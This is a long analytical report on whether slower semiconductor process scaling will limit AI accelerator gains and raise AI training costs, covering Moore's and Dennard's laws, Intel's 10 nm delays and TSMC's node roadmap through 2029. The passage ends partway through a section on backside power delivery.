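# Whether slower semiconductor development will limit AI hardware gains and change forecasts of training cost

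## How chip manufacturing enters a forecast of AI training cost

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the developer pays for the chips that perform them and the electricity those chips use. For more than half a century, manufacturers have fitted ever smaller transistors, the switches that carry out a chip's work, onto each new generation of chips, and computing has become far cheaper. New generations of manufacturing technology now arrive more slowly, and each brings a smaller improvement. Some forecasts of AI computing assume that this slowdown will also affect AI chips, and they estimate the cost of training on that basis.

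Forecasting AI training cost from progress in chip manufacturing involves how many transistors fit on a chip, how much each one costs to make, how fast the finished chip calculates, and how much calculation a dollar buys. These quantities are easy to confuse, but they have not always moved together.

### Chips, operations and process nodes

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes their advantage over general-purpose processors partly to parallelism. AI algorithms need many identical, independent calculations, and an accelerator does them at the same time instead of in sequence, as a general-purpose processor would.

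Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second, and training compute is the total number used to train a model. A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number (32, 16, 8 or 4). Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but as CSET notes, low-precision arithmetic needs fewer transistors for the same calculation. A chip can therefore gain speed by changing format even if its transistors stay the same.

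A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" look like measurements, and node names once were. The journalist Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020) that the number used to stand for two roughly equal dimensions: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls current, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Manufacturers typically made both 30% smaller with each generation. This roughly halved the area each transistor took up (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit in the same space.

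Node names began to diverge from chips' physical dimensions in the mid-1990s. Gates at the 130 nm node measured 70 nm, while those at Intel's 22 nm node of 2011 measured 26 nm. In the industry roadmap that the article cites, 5 nm chips have a spacing of 48 nm between gates and 36 nm between wires. A forecaster therefore has to compare transistor densities, not node names, to work out the gain from one node to the next.

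### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the cost of a transistor

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) observed that adding components to a chip lowers the cost per component by spreading the cost of the silicon and package over more of them. Beyond some point, faulty chips become so common that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, roughly doubling every year.

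Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the growth in the number of components on the most complex chips, which had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly layouts that wasted less of the surface. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The familiar version of Moore's law, with its two-year doubling, therefore already reflects a slowdown. His breakdown also shows that a chip can hold more transistors simply because it is bigger, without any progress in density.

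Later writers define Moore's law differently. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) defines it as an exponential fall in the cost of making a transistor. CSET uses the more common definition, a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and takes "slowing" to mean that density takes longer to double. A claim that Moore's law is dead may therefore be true of cost but not of transistor count.

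Dennard scaling is a separate regularity, about power. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described it in 1974, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through the arithmetic. Suppose every dimension and every voltage shrinks by a factor κ, typically 1.4. Then κ² as many gates (small switching circuits) fit in the same area. Each has 1/κ of the old capacitance, which is the amount of charge it must move per volt. The clock can run κ times faster, and the square of the voltage falls to 1/κ². Power per unit of area is the product of these four terms:

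κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

Twice as many transistors could therefore run 1.4 times faster on the same power. Actual chips never followed this ideal exactly, since supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and power density rose even when voltages later fell.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post on the data behind it, attributes this to two limits. Engineers had difficulty reducing the voltage below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer under the gate leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. The post dates the halt to 2007, when processor clock rates stopped rising. The formula explains why the two stopped together. If voltage stays fixed, power density doubles with each generation when clock rates keep rising, and still grows by a factor of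 1.4 when they don't. Transistor counts kept growing, but more transistors now meant more heat and a larger electricity bill.

Cost per transistor stopped falling later, by most accounts at the 28 nm node. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, dates the change to 2011 and reports rising costs since then. Zvi Or-Bach, chief executive of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, made the 28 nm claim in 2014. He later reported that Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". Or-Bach has an interest in this claim, because his article goes on to recommend stacked chips. TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* repeats his account, so it is not independent support.

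The analyst Ben Bajarin's more recent *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5, a node of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and about $11 at TSMC's newer A16 node. His model is proprietary, and he is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures. The sources disagree on whether cost per transistor has been flat or rising since 28 nm, but none shows it still falling at close to its earlier rate.

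The price per transistor doesn't by itself determine the cost of training, because AI developers buy operations, and the number of operations per transistor can change. If a new number format halves the number of transistors needed for each multiplication, the silicon for that multiplication costs half as much even at a constant price per transistor. The price developers pay also covers memory, packaging and the seller's profit.

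### From dollars to operations to capability

Two identities connect chips to training cost. Both follow from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who treat hardware as a function that converts dollars into operations and algorithms as a function that converts operations into performance. The hardware half gives:

training compute = spending on computing × operations obtained per dollar

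*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, gives figures for the last term. An Nvidia H100 accelerator costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Each dollar of purchase price therefore buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year of use.

That is a peak figure, and real runs fall short of it because chips sit idle while waiting for data. Training achieves 30 to 75% of peak speed, according to Asterisk. An illustrative run of 10²⁵ FLOP might last three months at 40% of peak. Each dollar of hardware would provide 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, so the developer would need $100 million of H100s. The chips can be used again after the run, and if they last four years, three months of work uses up a sixteenth of their value, about $6 million. "Training cost" can mean either sum, and *GATE* lists further costs of large runs, including cooling,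 networking, electricity and specialised staff.

Forecasts more often apply the identity to growth rates, where the yearly factors multiply. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives an example. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports four- to fivefold a year). If chips only double in efficiency over those two years, spending has to grow eightfold, or nearly threefold a year. For comparison, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value that each run uses up.

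The two factors are not fully independent. A buyer of a few accelerators pays about the same for each, but *GATE* assumes that when the whole world spends more on chips, the supply chain strains and each further unit of computing costs more. Heavy spending can then lower operations per dollar even if the technology doesn't change. Analysts usually track operations per dollar through price-performance, which is peak computing speed per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that price-performance has risen about 49% a year since 2023 across actual spending on AI chips.

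The second identity concerns a fixed level of ability:

cost of a given capability = compute it requires ÷ operations obtained per dollar

Algorithmic efficiency lowers the numerator, because better training methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. Most of the fall came from algorithmic efficiency. The compute required was halving every nine months, which explains a factor of about 40 over the four years. Accelerators were doubling in price-performance about every two years, which explains a further factor of 4. Multiplying the two gives about 160, close to the observed fall.

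Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which the same budget buys a better model. The cost of the largest training runs can therefore rise every year while the cost of matching the previous year's best model falls. Anyone claiming that slower chips will raise "the cost of AI" has to specify which of these costs they mean.

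### Turning a cadence into a yearly rate

Manufacturers describe progress by chip generation, while forecasters use annual rates. If each generation multiplies some quantity by d, and the time between generations (the cadence) is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of d^(1/T) per year. The root accounts for compounding. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 41% a year, not 50%, because 50% annual growth would multiply it by 2.25 in two years.

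| Gain per step (d) | Years between steps (T) | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 | 41% | 32× |
| 2× | 2.5 | 32% | 16× |
| 2× | 3 | 26% | 10× |
| 1.6× | 2 | 26% | 10× |
| 1.6× | 3 | 17% | 5× |

A slowdown can come from a longer T, a smaller d, or both. A manufacturer that keeps to a two-year schedule while its gain per step shrinks from 2 to 1.6 has slowed about as much as one that still doubles but takes three years to do it. Headlines about delays reflect only a longer T. It also matters which quantity d refers to, because a node may improve density by one factor and speed or energy use by a very different one.

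The rate then goes into the first identity. In the worked case above, if chips doubled in performance every three years instead of every two, they would improve 1.6-fold over two years, and spending would have to grow tenfold rather than eightfold. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a similar split. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing will grow 2.25-fold a year, from a 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency and a 1.65-fold gain in chip production. That efficiency gain is equivalent to doubling every 2.3 years. If efficiency doubled every three years instead, it would grow 1.26-fold a year, and total growth would fall to about 2.1-fold, provided that chip production still grew at the same rate.

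### The cadence model

The cadence model is the assumption that yearly gains in accelerators fall in line with the slowdown of process nodes. The Asterisk essay sets out the reasoning from end to end. It writes training compute as training time × number of chips × peak speed × the share of peak speed achieved. Runs already last months and cannot stretch much further, so growth has to come from more chips or faster ones. Faster chips come mainly from smaller transistors, and the essay expected physical limits to stop the shrinking within a decade. Developers who wanted to stay on trend would then need far more chips, at far greater cost. The argument has three links:

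1. Process nodes arrive more slowly, or bring less, for technical reasons.
2. Accelerators improve more slowly because the nodes do.
3. Training compute then falls below its trend, or training cost rises above it.

Chip manufacturing, accelerator performance and training compute can each slow down separately. If a manufacturer falls behind through its own choices while a competitor keeps going, the delay is weak evidence that the technology is slowing. Accelerators may gain from larger chips, new number formats or better design even while transistors improve slowly. They may also stall because of other limits, such as memory bandwidth. According to Asterisk, peak computing speed rose 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the bandwidth of ordinary memory rose only 30-fold. If accelerators do improve more slowly, developers may keep training compute on trend by spending more, but with a fixed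 budget compute will fall below trend. Better algorithms can offset either effect for anyone who only wants a given capability.

A shortage of chips can be mistaken for a slowdown in nodes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario, projects that growth in the world's AI computing will fall from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes this mainly to a bottleneck around EUV lithography, the technique of printing chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The bottleneck limits how many chips factories can produce, so it could slow growth even if every new node arrived on time with its full gain.

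Eight cases test the three links, and the earliest concerns Intel, which for years brought out new process nodes on a two-year schedule.

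## Intel's two-year schedule and the delay of its 10-nanometre chips

Intel designs processors and, unlike most chip companies, makes them in its own factories. From about 2007 it released products on a schedule it called "tick-tock". A tick brought a new process node, and the next tock brought a new chip design on the same node. Intel took one step a year, so a new node arrived every two years.

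Intel had long presented itself as the guardian of Moore's law, so observers tended to judge the whole industry's progress by Intel's schedule. When its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced a longer interval between chip generations in July 2015, Fortune (2015) reported it as a general slowdown in semiconductor manufacturing advances.

### From two years to five

Intel's schedule began to slip with the 14 nm node, which it started manufacturing in 2014. According to Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015), Krzanich told investors that the last two transitions had lengthened its cadence to "closer to 2.5 years than two". eWeek's *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017* reports that observers had expected the first 10 nm processor, Cannonlake, in 2016. Intel moved it to the second half of 2017 and filled the gap with a third 14 nm product. The decision was partly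 commercial. Krzanich said customers valued a predictable schedule as much as the newest technology, and the finance chief, Stacy Smith, said Intel would put off buying some 10 nm equipment.

Intel made the change formal in early 2016 in its annual report for 2015 (*Form 10-K*), which gives the interval between nodes as "approximately every two to three years" and announces longer use of both 14 nm and 10 nm. The Next Web's *Intel is ditching its tick-tock chip development strategy* (2016) interpreted this as the end of tick-tock. A three-step sequence replaced it, which AnandTech describes as process (a new node), architecture (a new design) and optimization (a refinement).

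Intel also missed the new date for its 10 nm node. In April 2018, according to Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), the company was shipping small quantities and moved volume production from the second half of 2018 into 2019. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Intel Qualifying 10nm Ice Lake CPUs* (2019) reports, Krzanich's successor, Bob Swan, expected to qualify Ice Lake, the first 10 nm product meant for large volumes, within the quarter. The total delay is about four years if counted from 2015, the original date according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, or three years if counted from 2016, the date eWeek gives.

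A longer interval doesn't by itself mean slower progress, because Intel was also aiming for larger steps. It targeted a 2.4-fold gain in density at 14 nm and a 2.7-fold gain at 10 nm. Converting each target into a yearly rate gives:

| Transition | Target gain in density | Years taken | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm to 14 nm | 2.4× | 2.5 | 42% |
| 14 nm to 10 nm, as planned in July 2015 | 2.7× | about 3 | 39% |
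| 14 nm to 10 nm, as it turned out | 2.7× | about 5 | 22% |

Based on Intel's targets, density growth kept to its traditional rate of 41% a year with the 14 nm node, even though the node arrived late, and would have nearly matched that rate with the 10 nm node under the 2015 plan. Growth fell well below the old rate only when Intel delayed 10 nm again, from 2017 to 2019, although the press had announced a slowdown in 2015.

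### Why the 10 nm node was late

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest detail they can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

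Here k is a factor that depends on the process. In the 2010s the most advanced machines in volume production used 193 nm ultraviolet light, with a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm, according to *Intel vylepšil svůj 1,8nm proces* on the Czech technology site Cnews.cz, so an EUV machine can print much finer lines in a single exposure. Intel planned its 10 nm node without EUV, and in 2015 Krzanich described the wait for a new kind of lithography as the longest so far.

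Without EUV, a factory can still make finer patterns than a single exposure allows by using multi-patterning, which builds one dense layer out of several coarser patterns. The title of Intel's 2017 conference paper on its 10-nanometre process, reproduced by the industry blog ALD Financials (2018), names the method as self-aligned quad patterning. The factory prints a line, coats its two sides with a thin film and removes the original line, leaving two narrower lines. A second round turns the two into four.

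Krzanich said in 2018 that some features of Intel's 10 nm chips needed four, five or six layers of patterning. Each pass takes time, must line up with earlier ones and may introduce a defect. If a hypothetical chip had ten critical layers and each pass ruined 1% of the chips, the yield, or share of chips that survive, would be 0.99¹⁰ (about 90%) with one pass per layer and 0.99⁵⁰ (about 61%) with five. The lower yield would make each good chip cost about 50% more, even before the cost of the extra passes. Krzanich maintained that Intel's 10 nm transistors worked and performed as planned, and that the remaining task was to reduce defects and cost.

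The density target made that task harder. Krzanich said other manufacturers typically aimed to increase density by a factor of 1.5 to 2.0 per node, and he conceded that Intel "bit off a little too much" by aiming for 2.7. Intel planned to return to a factor of 2.4 at its 7 nm node, which would also be its first to use EUV.

New materials may have contributed to the delay. The title of the 2017 paper lists cobalt for the shortest wires, and Krzanich had mentioned changes of material among the difficulties in 2015. But in 2018 he attributed the low yields to patterning, so it is unclear whether cobalt caused any of the delay.

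This explanation comes from an executive accounting to investors for a missed target. The analyst Ian Cutress puts more of the blame on Intel's judgement, writing in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026) that Intel was slow to adopt EUV in the 10 nm era and that its caution caused years of delay. Later events also suggest that Krzanich's account was incomplete. In July 2020 Intel disclosed that yields at 7 nm were about a year behind plan, although that node used EUV and had the easier density target.

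### TSMC and the accelerators of 2016 to 2020

TSMC was starting volume production of its first 7 nm process in April 2018, just as Intel postponed 10 nm. Both processes relied on multi-patterning without EUV. Despite their different names, they were in the same density class, although Tom's Hardware cautioned that they were not entirely on par. TSMC's progress suggests that the lack of EUV was not the decisive obstacle for Intel.

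TSMC had taken smaller steps, going from 16 nm to 10 nm and then to 7 nm. Two gains of 1.64 times multiply to 2.7, so a manufacturer that stays within the usual range can match Intel's single step in two, and can solve the problems of the first before starting the second. The limits of the older lithography slowed both companies, but only Intel's combination of choices led to a five-year interval.

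Companies other than Intel manufactured the leading AI accelerators of the period. TSMC made Nvidia's P100 (2016) on a 16 nm process, the V100 (2017) on a 12 nm refinement of it, and the A100 (2020) at 7 nm. Google's TPUs of 2017 and 2018 were 16 nm chips. Nvidia adopted 7 nm for its data-centre accelerators two years after TSMC brought the process into volume production, so its timetable probably didn't depend on when the node became available. Before it moved to 7 nm, Nvidia had already made its chips several times faster at AI arithmetic with little change in the transistors.

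The delay hurt Intel's own products. Its 2015 annual report describes Knights Landing, a 14 nm processor with up to 72 cores for highly parallel work, which Intel intended to release in 2016. Intel cancelled a planned 10 nm successor in 2017. Because Intel had tied new chip designs to new nodes, in 2018 it was still selling processors based on a 2015 design. Krzanich claimed that refinements since the first 14 nm products in 2014 had raised performance by more than 70%, or about 14% a year. This company figure combines improvements in manufacturing and design.

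Intel's delays could have held back accelerators indirectly, because an AI server also needs a general-purpose processor to coordinate its work. Buyers had an alternative here too. Nvidia had used Intel processors in its earlier DGX servers, but for the DGX A100 of 2020 it chose AMD processors, whose computing cores TSMC made at 7 nm. Intel lost business because of its delays, but there is little sign that they slowed AI training.

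### 18A, 14A and the move to High-NA EUV

Intel's most advanced node in production is 18A. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, volume production began in the second half of 2025 with parts of the notebook processors code-named Panther Lake. In November 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive since March 2025, put the yield at 70%, up from a level he called "horrible". He didn't specify the kind of yield, so the figure may include chips that pass basic electrical tests but fall short on speed or power.

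Tan also announced a first outside customer for 18A. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that Intel named neither the customer nor the size of the deal, and that trade reports had linked Microsoft to the node a year earlier. The announcement is weak evidence that Intel has become a real alternative to TSMC for accelerator makers.

Intel plans to mass-produce its next node, 14A, in 2028, a commitment Shilov (2026) reported in July in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*. In October Intel (2026) released version 0.9 of the design kit, the rules and transistor models customers use to design their chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available*, the final kit is due in early 2027 and low-volume production in the second half of that year. If Intel keeps to this plan, 14A will follow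 18A by roughly two and a half to three years, close to the interval Krzanich described in 2015. TSMC plans volume production of its A14 node for the second half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), so this time the two companies' schedules nearly coincide.

Intel has also reversed its attitude to new lithography. High-NA EUV machines use the same wavelength of light as earlier EUV machines but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the formula above, the smallest feature shrinks to 0.6 of its former size (0.33 ÷ 0.55), though Cutress puts the improvement at roughly a third. One exposure can replace two or three. In July 2026 Intel confirmed that it was using High-NA in volume production for some layers of some Panther Lake chips.

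The 18A node doesn't need High-NA machines, since Intel has qualified the same layers on ordinary EUV equipment. Cutress interprets Intel's use of High-NA on 18A as practice for 14A, on a node where a failure would do little harm. In September Intel reported more than a million wafers processed with High-NA, but the count includes tool tests and research, so it doesn't measure commercial output.

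High-NA may not save money yet. A machine costs close to $380 million, two to three times as much as an ordinary EUV machine. Cutress cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary one. At that ratio, a High-NA exposure saves money only if it replaces at least three ordinary exposures. SemiAnalysis expected High-NA to become cheaper for most layers around 2030, and TSMC plans no High-NA volume production before that year, according to TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*.

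The new optics also make large accelerators harder to produce, because they halve the area a machine can expose at once, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so a factory would have to print a chip of that size in two halves and join them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026) reports that this stitching lowers output from 175 to 125 wafers an hour, and that a tiny misalignment at the seam can break connections. Designers can avoid the seam by dividing the chip into smaller pieces within one package, or the industry can move to larger masks, which would require changes to equipment throughout the supply chain.

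### What a forecaster can take from Intel's delay

Part of Intel's experience applies to every manufacturer, because finer features require either more passes or more expensive machines. Krzanich's 2018 remark that advanced processes were "taking longer and costing more" applies to expensive High-NA machines as well as to multi-patterning. Intervals of two and a half to three years are therefore a reasonable assumption for future nodes, but five years is not, because Intel's five-year interval followed largely from its own density target and its late adoption of EUV. A forecaster who extrapolated that interval in 2019 would have applied a density growth rate of 22% a year to accelerators made by other companies.

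The rising cost also makes each company's mistakes matter more. Intel said in its report for 2015 that expensive factories had already reduced the number of companies able to manufacture at the leading edge. Intel's delay did not affect accelerators because Nvidia and Google were already using another manufacturer. If TSMC made a comparable misjudgement, the designers who depend on it would have few alternatives, and Intel's 18A process has only just gained its first outside customer.

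## TSMC's process generations from 2020 to its 2029 plans

TSMC makes most of the leading AI accelerators, so a slowdown at TSMC, unlike Intel's delays, can affect them directly. TSMC has largely kept to its schedule since 2020, so mistakes like those behind Intel's late 10 nm chips are unlikely to explain any slowdown in its progress.

### Longer intervals and smaller gains

The table gives the gains TSMC claims for each node over an earlier one. Dates after 2025 are plans. The speed gain assumes unchanged power and the power saving assumes unchanged speed, so a designer can take either in full or part of each. "Logic" density refers to circuits that calculate, while "chip" density is TSMC's figure for a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits.

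| Node | Volume production | Years since earlier node | Gain in density | Gain in speed | Saving in power | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm (N5) | 2020 | about 2 | about 1.8× (logic) | 15% | 30% | N7 |
| 3 nm (N3) | late 2022 | about 2.5 | 1.6–1.7× (logic) | 10–15% | 25–30% | N5 |
| 2 nm (N2) | late 2025 | about 3 (after N3) | over 1.15× (chip) | 10–15% | 25–30% | N3E, a version of N3 |
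| A16 (plan) | late 2026 or 2027 | 1–2 (after N2) | 1.07–1.10× (chip) | 8–10% | 15–20% | N2P, a version of N2 |
| A14 (plan) | second half of 2028 | about 3 | 1.23× (logic), 1.2× (chip) | 10–15% | 25–30% | N2 |
| A13 (plan) | second half of 2029 | 1 | 1.06× (logic) | – | about 5% | A14 |
| A12 (plan) | 2029 | about 2 | – | – | – | A16 |

Between 5 nm and 3 nm, logic density grew by 21 to 24% a year. The planned step from 2 nm to A14 is much slower:

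1.23^(1/3) ≈ 1.07, or about 7% a year

At that rate, density takes ten years to double. The slowdown comes more from the smaller gain per generation than from the longer interval between generations. A 1.23-fold gain like A14's every two years instead of three would raise density by 11% a year, while a 1.8-fold gain every three years would raise it by 22%.

The other gains have slowed less than density growth. A chip that does the same work with 25 to 30% less power does 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per joule, an improvement of 10 to 13% a year over three years. This directly benefits a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, so density growth alone would understate A14's value to the operator. Speed at constant power improves by only 3 to 5% a year.

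The choice of baseline can also inflate a gain. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported TSMC's claim that A14 will be 50% more energy-efficient than N2P. That figure compares A14 using a new library of circuit cells (the standard building blocks of a design) with N2P in its basic form. With optimized cells for both, A14 consumes 23% less power, a 30% gain in efficiency. Designers can therefore already get some of the claimed improvement at 2 nm by using optimized cells.

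TSMC's record suggests that the slowdown is technical. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, 2 nm production began that year as planned, so the three-year interval was intended. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei told investors that developing a node such as A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

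TSMC's competitors are no faster. Intel's 14A is due in the same year as A14, and Samsung has delayed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029, according to International Business Times Australia's *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process, Widening Technology Gap With Rival Samsung*. Analysts cited in the article say Samsung chose to improve its 2 nm yields first. Even so, no manufacturer plans to return to the old pace, which supports the first link of the cadence model.

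### The April 2026 roadmap

TSMC (2026) presented its plans up to 2029 at a symposium in April. A13 is an optical shrink of A14, in which the factory prints the same design at 97% of its original length and width, reducing its area by about 6%. Customers can reuse their A14 designs almost unchanged. TSMC also announced N2U, a refinement of its 2 nm process planned for 2028. Compared with N2P, N2U offers only 2 to 3% more logic density, plus either 3 to 4% more speed or 8 to 10% less power.

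TSMC's roadmap sets different schedules for phone and PC chips and for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) explains that phone and PC makers will get a new node every year, with small gains and little need for redesign. AI chips will get one every two years, first A16 and then A12. Their designers care less about cost but need a larger improvement to justify adopting a new node.

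A two-year interval resembles the classic version of Moore's law, but the improvement at each step is much smaller. TSMC is announcing nodes more often without increasing density any faster. It hasn't published gains for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 does on N2. If so, chip density on the AI track will grow by a factor of 1.28 to 1.32 between N2 in 2025 and A12 in 2029, or 6 to 7% a year. On the other track, A14 and A13 together give 1.30 times the logic density of N2 over the same four years, also about 7% a year.

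None of these nodes requires High-NA EUV, the costlier kind of lithography that Intel has adopted. TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, said its engineers could still get improvements from existing EUV machines and called High-NA "very, very expensive". In *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U* (van Gerven, 2026), the analyst Dan Hutcheson gives another reason, which is that TSMC's customers dislike High-NA's halved exposure area. TSMC started developing High-NA lithography in 2025, so it could still adopt it later.

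Intel also put off new lithography before it had trouble with its 10 nm process, but it was aiming for a 2.7-fold gain in density, while TSMC is aiming for 1.23-fold. The smaller target makes a similar failure less likely, but it also means density will increase slowly.

TSMC's plans for packaging are far more ambitious. Its CoWoS technology places several chips and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base. The largest version in production covers 5.5 times the area that an ordinary lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC plans a version of 14 times that area for 2028, with room for about ten large computing chips and 20 memory stacks. That is a 2.5-fold increase in two years, or about 60% a year. An accelerator can therefore gain far more transistors than it would from density growth alone, although the extra silicon costs money and uses power.

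### Is A16 late, and will A14 come early?

TSMC (2024) introduced A16 in April 2024 and planned production for 2026. Its annual report for 2024 specified volume production in the second half of 2026, and the company still gave that date in October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. TSMC's April 2026 roadmap moved volume production to 2027.

Zhang attributed the change to customers, saying that A16 would be ready in 2026 but that "actual product ramp depends on customers". Later reports fit this explanation. In August the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported that TSMC had finished developing and verifying A16 and would start mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC, processo A16 a 1,6 nm pronto* adds that documents for TSMC's June shareholder meeting still gave the second half of the year. The dates are compatible if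 a few wafers go into production late in 2026 and large volumes follow in 2027.

A technical delay remains possible. A16 is TSMC's first node to deliver power from the back of the chip, a technology the company had originally planned to introduce with N2P. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* notes that the reasons for the change were unclear. The change didn't alter the target year, since N2P with backside power was also due in 2026. The two explanations can also overlap, because a customer may postpone its product when early yields are poor or prices are high. Zhang's account is more plausible, but it comes from the company whose schedule is in question. For accelerators, the dispute concerns a year at most.

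Reports about A14, by contrast, suggest earlier production. In September 2026 Clubic's *TSMC accélère* relayed a claim that pilot production would begin in April 2027 and volume production later that year, although it also gave 2028 as the date for large-scale production. The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* cites a J.P. Morgan analyst note, circulated on social media, that predicts mass production in the first half of 2028.

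TSMC hasn't confirmed either date. Wei said in July that customers were submitting A14 designs ahead of schedule, but in November the company still expected risk production (trial manufacturing before the process is fully proven) in the second half of 2027 and mass production a year later. An early A14 would raise density growth only modestly, from about 7% a year to 9% if mass production began in the first half of 2028, or 11% if it began in late 2027. Even 11% is about half the rate between 5 nm and 3 nm.

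### Why memory cells shrink less than logic

SRAM is a fast memory on the same chip as the logic, and accelerators use it to hold the data they are about to process. An SRAM cell normally stores one bit in six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing.

This cell is hard to shrink because its loop must be strong enough to keep its bit while the chip reads it, yet weak enough for the chip to overwrite it. Manufacturing leaves random differences between transistors, and these matter more as transistors get smaller. In logic, a signal passes through many transistors, so some of the differences average out, but this doesn't happen in an SRAM cell. A chip contains hundreds of millions of these cells, and nearly all of them have to work. Designers therefore can't always use the smallest transistors the process allows.

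Layout is the other obstacle to shrinking SRAM. Logic has become denser in recent years partly because engineers rearranged standard circuits to waste less space. They had already packed the SRAM cell about as tightly as they could, because a chip repeats it so many times. In TSMC's 3 nm N3E process, logic was about 1.6 times as dense as at 5 nm, but the SRAM cell was the same size.

The effect on a whole chip depends on its mix of circuits. TSMC's chip density assumes 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware. If those are shares of the area, the area after a move from N2 to A14, as a fraction of the old area, is:

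0.5 ÷ 1.23 + 0.3 ÷ (SRAM gain) + 0.2 ÷ (analogue gain)

If neither SRAM nor analogue circuits shrank at all, the chip would take up 0.91 times its previous area, so the 23% gain in logic density would make it only 10% denser. TSMC claims close to 20%. That would require SRAM and analogue circuits together to become roughly 1.13 to 1.17 times as dense, depending on how close to 20% the real figure is. Memory therefore appears to be shrinking again at A14, though still more slowly than logic. An accelerator with a larger share of SRAM than TSMC's typical chip would gain a little less from the move to A14.

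### Moving the power supply to the back of the chip

In a conventional chip, signal and power wires share the layers above the transistors. These layers get more crowded as transistors shrink. This crowding increases the voltage lost on the way to the transistors, according to the journalist 황 (2026) in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*.

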